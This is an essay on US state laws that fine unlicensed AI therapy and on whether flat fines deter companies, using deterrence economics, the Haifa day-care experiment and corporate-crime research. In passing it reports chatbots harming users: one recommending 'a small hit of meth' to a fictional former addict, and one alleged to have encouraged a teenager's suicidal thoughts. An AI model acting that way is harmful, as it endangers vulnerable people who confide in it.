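# Will flat fines deter the deployment of unapproved AI in care settings?

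## The laws that fine unapproved AI in care

In the United States, each state decides who may work as a therapist, psychologist or doctor, and it is illegal to offer such care to the public without a state licence. Software cannot hold a licence, but many people now use chatbots for conversations that resemble therapy. Since 2025, several state legislatures have extended their licensing rules to cover AI. Some of these laws bar AI from acting as a therapist, others bar companies from presenting it as one, and most carry a fine with a fixed maximum for each violation, such as $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

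The effect of flat fines on companies and clinics depends partly on what the laws forbid and whom they cover. A fine is "flat" when the law fixes its amount or its maximum per violation, regardless of the violator's revenue. AI is "unapproved" when it does work that legally requires a professional licence or product authorisation it lacks. Care settings include clinics, hospitals and phone apps that offer therapy.

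### Illinois

Several later bills borrowed their wording from the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 1, 2025, after both chambers passed it unanimously, and it took effect immediately. The state's licensing agency, the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), enforces it. In its press release, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), IDFPR said the law's purposes included protecting patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers. The agency also cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict.

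Under section 20, the act's central ban, no individual, corporation or entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, through internet-based AI or by any other means, unless a licensed professional conducts it. An offer alone is a violation, so the state need not show that anyone was harmed. The act defines therapy as services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" is broad enough that it could cover a meditation app.

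Section 35 narrows the act through exceptions. The act does not apply to religious counselling, to peer support, or to self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". Peer support means help from people who have themselves lived with mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot would struggle to qualify. A company can instead use the self-help exception, which depends largely on what the product purports to be. State representative Bob Morgan said when the act passed into law that Illinoisans would keep their relaxation and calming apps. A product can fall anywhere between a calming app and a therapist, and a company can move it some way toward the exempt end by rewriting its marketing. The text is also unclear about general-purpose chatbots, which are not sold for health care but are used for it anyway. The act leaves the department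 and the courts to decide whether a chatbot's maker "offers" therapy when a user turns to it during a breakdown.

A second set of rules covers clinicians. A licensed professional may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and routine messages about logistics, and for what the act calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding referrals. The professional remains fully responsible for the system's interactions, outputs and use of data. Before recording or transcribing a session, the clinician must give the patient written notice of the AI and its purpose and obtain consent; accepting general terms of use does not count. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment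 plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so, as written, these limits do not bind psychiatrists.

Under Section 30, anyone found in violation "shall pay" a civil penalty "not to exceed $10,000 per violation". The department sets the amount after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. Payment is due within 60 days, and the order has the force of a court judgment.

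The act sets a maximum fine of $10,000 per violation and no minimum, so a department that saw little harm could ask for a few hundred dollars. The fine is flat only in the sense that a two-person start-up and a company with a billion users face the same maximum. The word "circumstances" may let the department fine the start-up less, but it can fine the larger company more than $10,000 only by finding more than one violation, and the act does not define what counts as one violation. The act also does not give injured people a right to sue.

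### Nevada and Utah

Nevada's ban on AI therapy products is narrower than the Illinois act and has a higher maximum fine. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect on July 1, 2025, a month before the Illinois act did. It applies to AI providers, meaning anyone who operates or provides an AI system. A provider may not state or imply that its system can give professional mental or behavioural health care, or that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, and may not knowingly program the system to make such claims. A provider also may not offer people in Nevada a system "specifically programmed" to deliver what would count as professional care if a human delivered it.

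The phrase "specifically programmed" matters for general-purpose chatbots because their makers can plausibly argue that they built an assistant for everything and did not program it for therapy. The ban on claims would still apply to them, but it would cover the chatbot's own statements only if the company knowingly caused them. A company violates the ban if it writes a chat platform character that introduces itself as a psychiatrist, but the case is less clear if a user wrote the character.

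The Nevada law allows a fine of up to $15,000 per violation. Nevada's Division of Public and Behavioral Health must sue to collect it, whereas the Illinois department can impose its penalty after its own hearing. Under the Nevada law, clinicians may not use AI to provide care directly to a patient. They may use it for scheduling, billing, records and session notes, but must check the accuracy of what it produces from those notes. A clinician who breaks these rules is not fined but commits unprofessional conduct and answers to the licensing board.

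The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, instead permits mental health chatbots under conditions. It covers any generative AI that converses much as a licensed therapist would, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. The second test makes it harder for suppliers to escape the law by avoiding the word "therapy". The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' health information or messages, may share them only within narrow exceptions, and may not use those messages to target users with advertisements for other products.

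Utah's fine is the smallest of the group, at up to $2,500 per violation, and a company that files a safety policy with the state can gain a legal defence, as the National Law Review noted. But a Utah court can also order disgorgement, which means giving up money the company received in violation of the law. Unlike a flat fine, that sum grows with the company's takings. On paper, Utah may be able to take more from a large, profitable violator than Illinois can, at least where it can tie the revenue to the breach.

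### The laws of 2026

Five more states followed between April and June 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed them with Illinois and Nevada, though "ban" describes some of these laws much better than others.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) prohibits companies from offering mental health services to the public, with or without AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they belong to an approved research study. A breach violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, so the Attorney General can enforce the law and an injured person can sue without waiting for a regulator (a private right of action). The definition of these services may leave a gap, since it covers those delivered "through therapeutic communications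 and therapeutic decisions", and a decision here means a final clinical determination. A company whose chatbot consoles and advises but never decides on a diagnosis or treatment could argue that the law doesn't apply to it, though a court might well disagree.

Maine started from the Illinois text. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had the same $10,000 ceiling when introduced in January, but the enacted version is enforced through existing trade and licensing law. According to Orrick's *Maine*, the law firm's tracker of AI statutes, a violation may count as an unfair trade practice, and a licensing board may discipline the clinician. Consumers can also sue under the same trade practices act, as the law firm Verrill (2025) noted in writing about an earlier Maine chatbot law.

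Rhode Island copied the Illinois ban almost word for word but left out the fine. The penalty clause in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) covers only breaches of confidentiality. The state's health office may investigate any violation, but the act sets no fine for offering AI therapy. Orrick's *Rhode Island* lists the penalty as unspecified and suggests that injunctions or the loss of a licence are probably available. The drafters also dropped "improve" from the definition of therapy, so the ban covers fewer services than Illinois's.

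That act took effect on passage, which Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) dates to June 22, 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, but that date belongs to a separate Rhode Island law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship. The companion law carries a fine of up to $15,000 per day. An operator whose AI companion lacks a protocol for suicidal users therefore faces a large stated penalty, while a company that openly sells AI therapy faces no stated penalty under the therapy act.

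Colorado and Tennessee restrict what companies may claim. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) prohibits wording in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs that represents the system as providing psychotherapy, implies that its output comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to a therapist's services, or claims therapist-style confidentiality. For companies, the enacted text bars only these claims, not the service itself, although Becker's Behavioral Health describes it as a prohibition on therapy chatbots. Wellness tools are exempt if they disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care and do not diagnose or treat disorders.

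Colorado can fine up to $20,000 for each deceptive trade practice and up to $5,000 for each violation by a licensed clinician, according to the bill's final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). The $20,000 maximum, which applies to companies, is the highest per-violation figure in any of these therapy laws. The staff expected minimal revenue from it, assumed that professionals would obey, and saw no need for extra enforcement money.

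Tennessee's law, which is less than a page long, bars anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system from advertising or representing that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). The penalty is at most $5,000 per violation, and individuals can sue. At a committee hearing, Senator Bo Watson worried that "develops" could cover companies that only build the underlying system. Idaho passed a similar ban in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes another in Nebraska's broader chatbot law.

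The table is based on the enacted texts, except for the Tennessee row (LexBlog), the Maine row (Orrick and Verrill), and Colorado's fines (the fiscal note). Maine's date comes from Becker's Behavioral Health, but Orrick gives July 14.

| State | Conduct banned | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; most clinical uses of AI by clinicians | $10,000 per violation | IDFPR | August 1, 2025 | Act gives no such right |
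| Nevada | Claiming that AI provides care; offering AI specifically programmed to provide it | $15,000 per violation; discipline for clinicians | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; licensing boards | July 1, 2025 | Act gives no such right |
| Utah | Running a mental health chatbot without the required disclosures and privacy limits | $2,500 per violation, plus disgorgement | Division of Consumer Protection | May 7, 2025 | Act gives no such right |
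| Colorado | Claiming that AI provides psychotherapy; AI therapy by clinicians without live involvement | $20,000 per violation; $5,000 for clinicians | Attorney General, district attorneys; licensing boards | August 12, 2026 | Act is silent |
| Maine | Offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | Remedies of the trade practices act; discipline for clinicians | Attorney General; licensing boards | July 29, 2026 | Yes, under the trade practices act |
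| Rhode Island | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | None for the ban itself | Executive Office of Health and Human Services | June 22, 2026 | Act is silent |
| Tennessee | Claiming that AI is or can act as a mental health professional | $5,000 per violation | State, under the Consumer Protection Act | July 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Vermont | Offering mental health services unless a professional provides them | Remedies of the Consumer Protection Act; discipline for clinicians | Attorney General; licensing bodies | June 17, 2026 | Yes |

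States also differ on what makes an AI system "approved". Illinois and Nevada have no way to approve the product itself, so an AI therapist stays unlawful there however well it performs in trials. Rhode Island exempts any tool that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, has reviewed and cleared. Vermont accepts an FDA-authorised product if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it and also reviews and approves the services. Colorado exempts FDA-authorised tools only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, which seems to exclude much of what the exemption would otherwise cover.

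California nearly joined the group, but its bill on AI and mental health professionals, SB 903, was vetoed. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) recorded that the bill cleared a Senate committee in April 2026. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

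### Companies and clinicians

Companies and clinicians have very different things to lose under these laws. A company that offers AI to the public usually holds no professional licence in the state, so it risks only a fine and perhaps an injunction. A licensing board can take away the licence, and therefore the livelihood, of a clinician who uses AI on patients. Nevada and Vermont rely on that threat alone to deter clinicians. Colorado also fines them, at a quarter of the rate for companies. Illinois caps fines at $10,000 for solo counsellors and technology companies alike, and a fine that large could badly hurt a solo counsellor.

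Clinics and hospitals fall between the two. A clinic is an entity, not a licensed individual, so in Illinois it would face the ordinary fine if it gave patients a therapy chatbot with no professional conducting the sessions. In Nevada it would probably count as an AI provider because it "operates" the system. It would then owe up to $15,000 per violation, while its staff would answer to their boards.

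The states also disagree about who is responsible for a faulty tool. Illinois makes the professional responsible for all of the system's output. Rhode Island holds clinicians responsible for their own judgement and oversight but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs, and Colorado's new consumer protection section likewise does not make them liable for defects that originate with the developer or deployer. A therapist in Chicago therefore has more reason to be cautious when choosing software than a therapist in Denver or Providence.

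## When a fine changes a company's decision

A company that sells AI therapy in Illinois can withdraw the product, change it, or carry on and risk the fine. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gave economists their standard account of such choices. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when it is worth more to them, on average, than the best other use of their time and money, so offenders need differ from other people only in their costs and benefits. He meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery, so it extends easily to a licensing law.

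### The deterrence condition

A company that cares only about money will comply when

n × f × p > g

Here g is what the company gains by breaking the law, f is the fine per violation, and n is the number of violations the regulator counts. The sanction probability, p, is the chance that someone notices a violation, investigates it, proves it and collects the money. The left side is the expected penalty.

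In a hypothetical example, an app offers AI therapy to 5,000 paying users in one state at $10 a month. It takes in $600,000 a year there and keeps 70% of that, or $420,000, as profit. For now, we assume that obeying the law would cost it the whole $420,000.

A single $10,000 fine would equal about nine days' profit, so the company would keep running the app even if it knew the fine was coming. If every counted violation led to a fine, the state would need to count 42 violations to cancel the year's gain. If the probability of a fine were 5%, each counted violation would cost the company only $500 on average, and the state would need to count 840. The table gives the break-even number for three of the state maximums, assuming the regulator always imposes the maximum.

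| Sanction probability | $10,000 per violation (Illinois) | $15,000 (Nevada) | $20,000 (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42 | 28 | 21 |
| 20% | 210 | 140 | 105 |
| 5% | 840 | 560 | 420 |
| 1% | 4,200 | 2,800 | 2,100 |

The highest maximum fine in the table is twice the lowest, while plausible sanction probabilities differ by far more than that. How violations are counted matters even more. The state easily passes 840 violations if each of the 5,000 users counts as a separate one, but it never gets close if the app counts as one continuing offer to the public.

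A company's gain from breaking the law is the difference between what it earns by doing so and what it would earn from its best lawful alternative, which may be much less than its whole profit. Suppose the app could stop calling itself therapy, fit within the Illinois exception for self-help materials, and keep 80% of its users. Breaking the law would then be worth only $84,000 a year. Nine certain fines would outweigh that gain, as would about 170 counted violations if the probability of a sanction were 5%. A flat fine is therefore much more likely to change how a company describes its product than to make it withdraw the product. This may be enough in Colorado and Tennessee, which mainly restrict what companies claim, but Illinois set out to stop the service itself.

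### How large the fine should be

Economists do not usually want a fine to stop every violation. They want it to stop the violations that do more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, set out the reasoning in a survey of the field. Suppose one violation brings the violator a gain g and does harm h to everyone else. Society is better off without it whenever h is larger than g. The violator, however, compares g with the expected fine, which is p × f. The two comparisons come out the same way if the expected fine equals the harm:

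p × f = h, and therefore f = h / p

The fine should equal the harm divided by the probability that the violator will have to pay it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham essentially made this point in 1789. If the state catches one violator in four, the fine should be four times the harm.

Suppose, again hypothetically, that each violation by the app does $2,000 of harm on average. At a 5% sanction probability, the right fine is $40,000, four times the Illinois maximum. The state's $10,000 would be enough only if the average harm were $500 or less, or if the sanction probability rose to 20%. Enforcement costs raise the right fine further. If the state spends k on each fine it imposes, a violation that does harm h and is sanctioned with probability p costs society h + pk on average, and Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine becomes h / p + k. A $15,000 hearing would raise the right fine in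 this example to $55,000.

The formula treats the fine as a price, which some violators will rightly pay because their gain exceeds the harm they cause. A legislature that bans something outright has usually decided that no such cases exist. Illinois seems to have taken roughly this view of AI therapy, since it provides no way for a good product to win approval. Becker showed that if the harm always exceeds the gain, and catching and punishing offenders costs nothing, the best number of offences is zero and the state need only set penalties high enough to eliminate them. Someone who thinks AI therapists help many people and seriously harm few would want f set by harm, and might find $10,000 quite adequate. But keeping them all off the market requires an expected penalty greater than the gain, which is much harder to achieve when an app is profitable.

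In Becker's analysis, a violator who is neutral about risk responds only to the product of p and f, so a state can halve its spending on detection, double the fine, and keep the same deterrence for less money. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies enormous fines and very few investigations. A state with a $10,000 maximum cannot make that trade once its fines reach the maximum. It can then deter more only by finding more violations, proving more of them, or counting the same conduct as more separate violations, all of which take staff.

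There are good reasons to limit the size of fines, though. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people consider very high penalties for mild breaches unfair, and that large, unlikely fines impose heavy risk on people who dislike risk. A violator who already faces the largest possible fine also has no reason to avoid doing something worse. The legislators who chose $10,000 may have had small counselling practices in mind, for which these are serious objections to an unlimited fine.

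Vague laws create a further problem if they lead regulators to fine companies that did nothing wrong. Fines deter companies that expect to pay more if they break the law than if they obey it, and wrongful fines shrink that difference. Suppose the app had a 5% chance of a fine if it broke the law and a 1% chance if it obeyed. Breaking the law would then raise its chance of a fine by only four percentage points, and the 840 violations would become 1,050. Wrongful fines also drive away lawful activity. The maker of a meditation app might leave Illinois over a small risk of a fine it did not deserve, particularly if it earned little there.

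### Limited assets, delay and managers

The figure of 840 violations is correct as an average, but if the state brings all the violations in one case, a company has a 95% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of an $8.4 million penalty. A company whose app earns $420,000 a year is unlikely to have $8.4 million.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of this difficulty. Someone is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what they legally owe, and Shavell thought this could realistically happen to firms as well as individuals. Suppose the company behind the app owns $1 million in total. It cannot lose more than that in fines, however many violations the regulator counts. With a 5% chance of being sanctioned, its expected penalty is therefore at most $50,000, which is far below the gain. The sanction probability would have to exceed 42% for the fine to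 deter the company. Counting violations more finely therefore does very little to deter a company with few assets, though it helps against a rich one.

Polinsky and Shavell note that firms may also hide wealth from enforcers by transferring it to related legal entities or moving it offshore. An AI provider could put its therapy product in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing and pays its income to the parent as licence fees.

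The Illinois law eases this problem by punishing the offer itself, whether or not it leads to an injury. Polinsky and Shavell explain that because most dangerous acts cause no injury, a fine for every dangerous act can be much smaller than a fine for the rare injury and still deter equally well. More violators can also afford to pay the smaller fine. The regulator must be able to detect the violation, which should be fairly easy for an advertisement and harder for private conversations.

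Delay also weakens the threat. Illinois allows 60 days for payment after the order, which may come years after the violation began. A company that expects a 20% annual return on its money would value a $10,000 fine three years away at about $5,800 today. Over those three years, the hypothetical app would earn $1.26 million. A start-up's founders may also expect to have sold or closed the company by then, in which case they would give the fine almost no weight.

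An order to stop would end the $420,000 a year, but it adds little deterrence because it takes away only what the company would have given up by obeying the law, and does so later. A company that expects nothing worse does best to carry on until the order arrives. The order protects users from that day on, but deterring the company takes a fine, repayment of past income, or the loss of some lawful business as well.

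A fine must also influence the managers who make the company's decisions. In the simplest theory this adds little difficulty, because a firm that faces the right expected fine will write contracts and monitor its staff to avoid violations. Polinsky and Shavell add that it makes no difference how a fine is split between firm and employee if the two can reallocate it by contract, and that the firm should be fined if the employee could not pay. But an employee with few assets has little to lose from any financial penalty the firm could impose, so they argue for sometimes threatening individuals with prison.

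A product manager whose bonus depends on growth gains personally when the app adds users. Shareholders bear most of the fine, perhaps after the manager has moved to another job. Prosecutors seldom make up for this by charging individuals. *Jobs and Punishment*, a 2023 paper on public attitudes to white-collar crime, reports that only 27% of corporate leniency agreements come with prosecutions of individuals. The Illinois ban does apply to individuals as well as corporations, so the state could in principle try to fine a founder personally. A $10,000 fine would matter more to most founders if they had to pay it themselves.

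### A solo therapist and a large company

Bentham called fixed fines "in the highest degree unequal" and wanted the law to set them as a share of the offender's fortune. Becker, who quotes him, disagreed. He argued that if the aim is to reduce society's losses rather than to make offenders suffer, the fine should depend on the harm done and not the offender's income, so a rich company and a poor one that do the same harm should pay the same.

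A hypothetical solo therapist who clears $80,000 a year would have to work for six and a half weeks to pay a $10,000 fine, while a hypothetical company with an annual profit of $1 billion would earn that much in about five minutes.

Becker is right that these figures alone do not prove the fine too small for the large company. A company with a thousand times as many users probably commits more violations, and if the regulator counts violations by user, the total penalty grows with the business. The flat fine then works much like a tax on each unit of harm. If the regulator counts by product, the company's gain grows with the business but the penalty does not, so Bentham's complaint applies in full. His complaint also partly applies when the violator dislikes risk. Most people would rather lose $500 for certain than take a one-in-twenty chance of losing $10,000, while a large company can treat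 the two as nearly the same.

The risk of losing her licence, rather than the fine, is probably what restrains the therapist. Suppose she could save $3,000 a year by letting a chatbot talk to her clients between sessions. If she has a 5% chance of being sanctioned, a $10,000 fine costs her $500 on average, so the saving is worth more than the fine unless she is very averse to risk. A 5% chance of losing her licence would cost her $4,000 on average, even if that meant losing only one year's income, and most suspended therapists would lose more than that from the damage to their practice. An AI provider has no licence to lose, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from the fine.

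### The day-care experiment

Becker's model groups all other influences on whether people offend, such as their willingness to do something illegal, into one term, which he treated as separate from the fine. But a field experiment suggests that a fine can itself make people more willing to offend.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. The fine was about $2.70 at the time, compared with a monthly fee of about $380 and a babysitter's wage of 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres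 had no fine. The six centres cancelled the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept recording late pickups for four more weeks.

| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

"A Fine Is a Price" reports that late pickups roughly doubled at day-care centers that fined parents for them. Lateness rose over several weeks and did not fall when the fine ended.

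Gneezy and Rustichini explain this mainly by what parents learned. The contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it. Many parents may have worried about something like losing their child's place, and so avoided being late too often. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. They tested this gradually, nothing worse happened, and they still knew it after the fine was removed. The paper's title suggests a related explanation, in which a favour that parents felt guilty about asking for became a service they could buy.

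A published maximum fine might have a similar effect on an AI provider, though the comparison is loose. Before 2025, a company that offered AI therapy had reason to fear licensing law, consumer protection suits and bad publicity, all of them hard to predict. A maximum fine of $10,000 is easier to budget for. But the parents knew the teacher would notice if they were late, and they had a personal relationship with her that the fine could spoil. A technology company has no such relationship with a state licensing agency, and its lawyers probably thought of fines as costs long before any legislature set one. The AI laws also leave the older threats in place. Clinicians are more like the parents, because professional duty already governs much of what they do, and a modest fine could conceivably lead them to treat an ethical decision as a financial one.

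A 2005 post on the economics blog Econlib quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who found the experiment's result hard to believe and looked into how the researchers had collected the data. He reported that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini then ran the experiment again and circulated a draft of the results. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) describes ten centres over 18 weeks, six of them with a 10-shekel fine. This time the researchers recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Late pickups again rose in the centres with a fine and stayed flat in the others. After the fine ended, late pickups in the centres that had charged it rose further, and the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness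 the most. The draft is a few pages long and promises a fuller analysis. A reader who commented under *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) thought that no journal had published it.

Later survey experiments found the opposite. Online respondents who read a description of the day-care situation said they would be late less often if fined, and would return to their old habits once the fine was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behavior of parents in Haifa, but the surveys had better controls. Together, the evidence suggests that a small fine can backfire among people who were restraining themselves for other reasons, but nobody yet knows how often it does. Gneezy and Rustichini made no general claim, and accepted that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

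### Evidence from companies

Companies may respond to fines differently than parents do, and most research on punishment concerns street crime. Van Rooij and Fine write in *How to Punish a Corporation* that the clearest pattern in that research is that a higher chance of punishment deters more than a larger punishment does. Punishment may also have no deterrent effect when its likelihood falls below some threshold. If so, the expected penalty overstates how much rare fines deter. A 1% chance of a $100,000 fine would deter less than a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine, even though the expected penalty is $1,000 in both cases.

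Becker knew of this pattern in 1968, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States supported it. He thought offenders enjoy risk, but a simpler explanation is that they misjudge the odds. Deterrence depends on the penalty people expect. Van Rooij and Fine report that corporate offenders often do not know how regulators enforce the law and have not noticed major cases against others. A company could therefore overestimate the threat from a new AI law that nobody has enforced yet, or ignore the law. Its first guess will probably change once the state has brought a few cases, or has gone several years without any.

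The evidence that fines deter companies is weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies of attempts to prevent corporate offending through new laws, inspections, punishments and combinations of these. New laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policies, such as inspections, had mixed results for companies but a modest, consistent effect on individuals. Combining methods had a small, consistent effect on both. Punitive sanctions, the category that includes fines, did less well. According to CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a summary on a US Justice Department site, the ten cross-sectional studies of punishment, taken together, found no significant effect on offending by companies.

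A later meta-analysis, *What Works?* by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), had similar results. It statistically pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies, grouped into law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and multiple treatments. Among the single methods, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations worked more reliably. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections with some industry education or cooperation, and expect a mixture of interventions to have the biggest effect.

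These findings do not show that fines fail. A cross-sectional study compares companies at a single point in time, and regulators tend to punish the worst offenders most, so companies with many fines may also have many violations. This can hide a deterrent effect. The pooled studies also cover very different conduct, including price-fixing, pollution and unsafe workplaces. Simpson and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality overall and observed that older studies were more likely to find an effect, perhaps because their designs were weaker. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the meta-analysis as long overdue but acknowledged that most of its tests had limits.

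Better data may be slow to arrive. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, explain that the United States has no national database of corporate crime comparable to its police statistics, and that agencies funding criminology mostly pay for research on street crime. They planned to finish an updated review by August 2021, but an evidence map by the research organisation 3ie lists it as ongoing.

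Still, the research gives legislators little reason to expect much from a fine alone. The methods with the best record require officials to visit, inspect and advise companies repeatedly, and Colorado's fiscal note included no extra money for that work.

A company that is fined may also never pay. Van Rooij and Fine report collection rates well below 50% at several US enforcement agencies, and only 4% at the Justice Department. If half of fined violators never pay, the sanction probability halves, and the company behind the invented app could risk twice as many counted violations.

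### Reputation

Small fines sometimes change what large companies do, and the usual explanation is reputation. Because a fine is public, customers may leave, hospitals may cancel contracts, and investors may worry about what else the regulator will find. These losses have no legal maximum and aren't limited to the state that imposed the fine.

Environmental law offers a direct test, because researchers can track a company's share price when news of a violation breaks. Any loss in value beyond the company's legal costs is a rough measure of damage to its reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an earlier study of violations from the 1980s and 1990s and confirmed its results. Share prices fell on the news, but the reputational part of the loss was not statistically significant. In more recent data, the falls were smaller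 and the reputational part was again not significant on average.

That is discouraging for anyone who hopes publicity will make up for a small fine, but AI therapy may differ from pollution. A polluter often harms people who are not its customers, and its customers may not care enough to switch. A therapy app's users are themselves at risk, and they tell it things they would tell few others, so news that a state has fined the app for posing as a therapist is directly relevant to whether they want to keep using it.

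In the app example, each user is worth $84 a year in profit. If a published $10,000 fine led 120 of the 5,000 users to leave for a year, the app would lose about as much from the publicity as from the fine. The combined loss would still be trivial compared with the $420,000 annual profit. If the company had 200,000 users across all states, losing 5,000 of them (2.5%) for a year would cost as much as its whole annual profit in the state that fined it. But the bad publicity only follows if the state acts, so the company would weigh that loss by the probability of a sanction. At a 5% probability, it would have to expect a sanction to drive away 100,000 users, half of its total, for a year before the risk to its reputation outweighed the gain.

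A national hospital group or a maker of a general-purpose chatbot might fear something on that scale, because therapy conversations are a small part of what it does and a scandal could damage the rest. The official finding behind the fine may matter more to such a company than the amount. A start-up that sells only AI therapy has much less to protect, and if few people have heard of it, coverage of the fine might even bring it some users.

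## How violations are found

A company risks a fine and the resulting bad publicity only if someone finds the violation. AI therapy mostly happens in private conversations on a user's phone, where a licensing agency would not normally see it.

### From violation to payment

The sanction probability is the product of four chances, because each step applies only to the cases that survived the one before:

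p = noticed × investigated × proved × paid

Suppose, for illustration, that a state notices half of all violations, investigates half of those, proves 60% of the cases it investigates and collects 80% of the fines it imposes. Each of these chances is at least 50%, but their product is 12%, so the company pays a fine for only about one violation in eight. At that rate, a $10,000 fine deters the example app, which gains $420,000 a year by breaking the law, only if the state counts at least 350 violations a year. The table changes one chance at a time and holds the other three fixed.

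| Change | Sanction probability | Violations the state must count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 350 |
| State notices 5% of violations, not 50% | 1.2% | 3,500 |
| State investigates everything it notices | 24% | 175 |
| State proves every case it investigates | 20% | 210 |
| State collects every fine | 15% | 280 |
| State collects 40% of fines, not 80% | 6% | 700 |

The first step, noticing violations, is the most likely to go far worse than the example assumes. If a state notices only 5% of violations, it would still need to count 840 even if it did the other three steps perfectly. The 80% for collection is probably too high as well, given the rates van Rooij and Fine report.

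### Complaints in Illinois

Mario Treto Jr., who heads Illinois's licensing department, said in August 2025 that enforcement would be based on complaints, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. His staff investigate complaints through the process they already use for reports about licensed and unlicensed professionals. Treto declined to discuss specific examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

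Relying on complaints suits cases against an unlicensed human counsellor, who has an office, clients who may feel cheated, and licensed competitors nearby. A chatbot's user is often the only person who sees the conversation. If she is satisfied, she has no reason to report it, and a successful complaint could take away a service she values. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support. A user who was harmed may not know that Illinois bans AI therapy, or may blame her illness. Even if she knows about the ban, she would have to send a government office a transcript of things she might not have told her family.

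Other people have better reasons to complain. Therapists see the advertisements and stand to lose clients, and relatives may look through a user's phone after a crisis. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports a case roughly like the second. Several states began investigating Character.AI, a site where users talk to AI characters, after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit alleged that one of its chatbots had encouraged a 14-year-old boy's suicidal thoughts. Such complaints would lead an agency to the most blatant advertising and the worst outcomes. An app that avoids the word "therapy" and does moderate harm to many people might attract neither kind of complaint.

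Still, even very rare complaints can expose a popular app. If each of the example app's 5,000 users had a one in 10,000 chance of complaining in a given year, the department would have a 39% chance of receiving at least one complaint. With 500 users the chance would be 5%, and with 100,000 users a complaint would be nearly certain. Complaint-based enforcement therefore tends to miss small apps more than large ones. But one complaint documents only one user's conversations, so a state that needs to count 350 violations has to get the rest of its evidence elsewhere.

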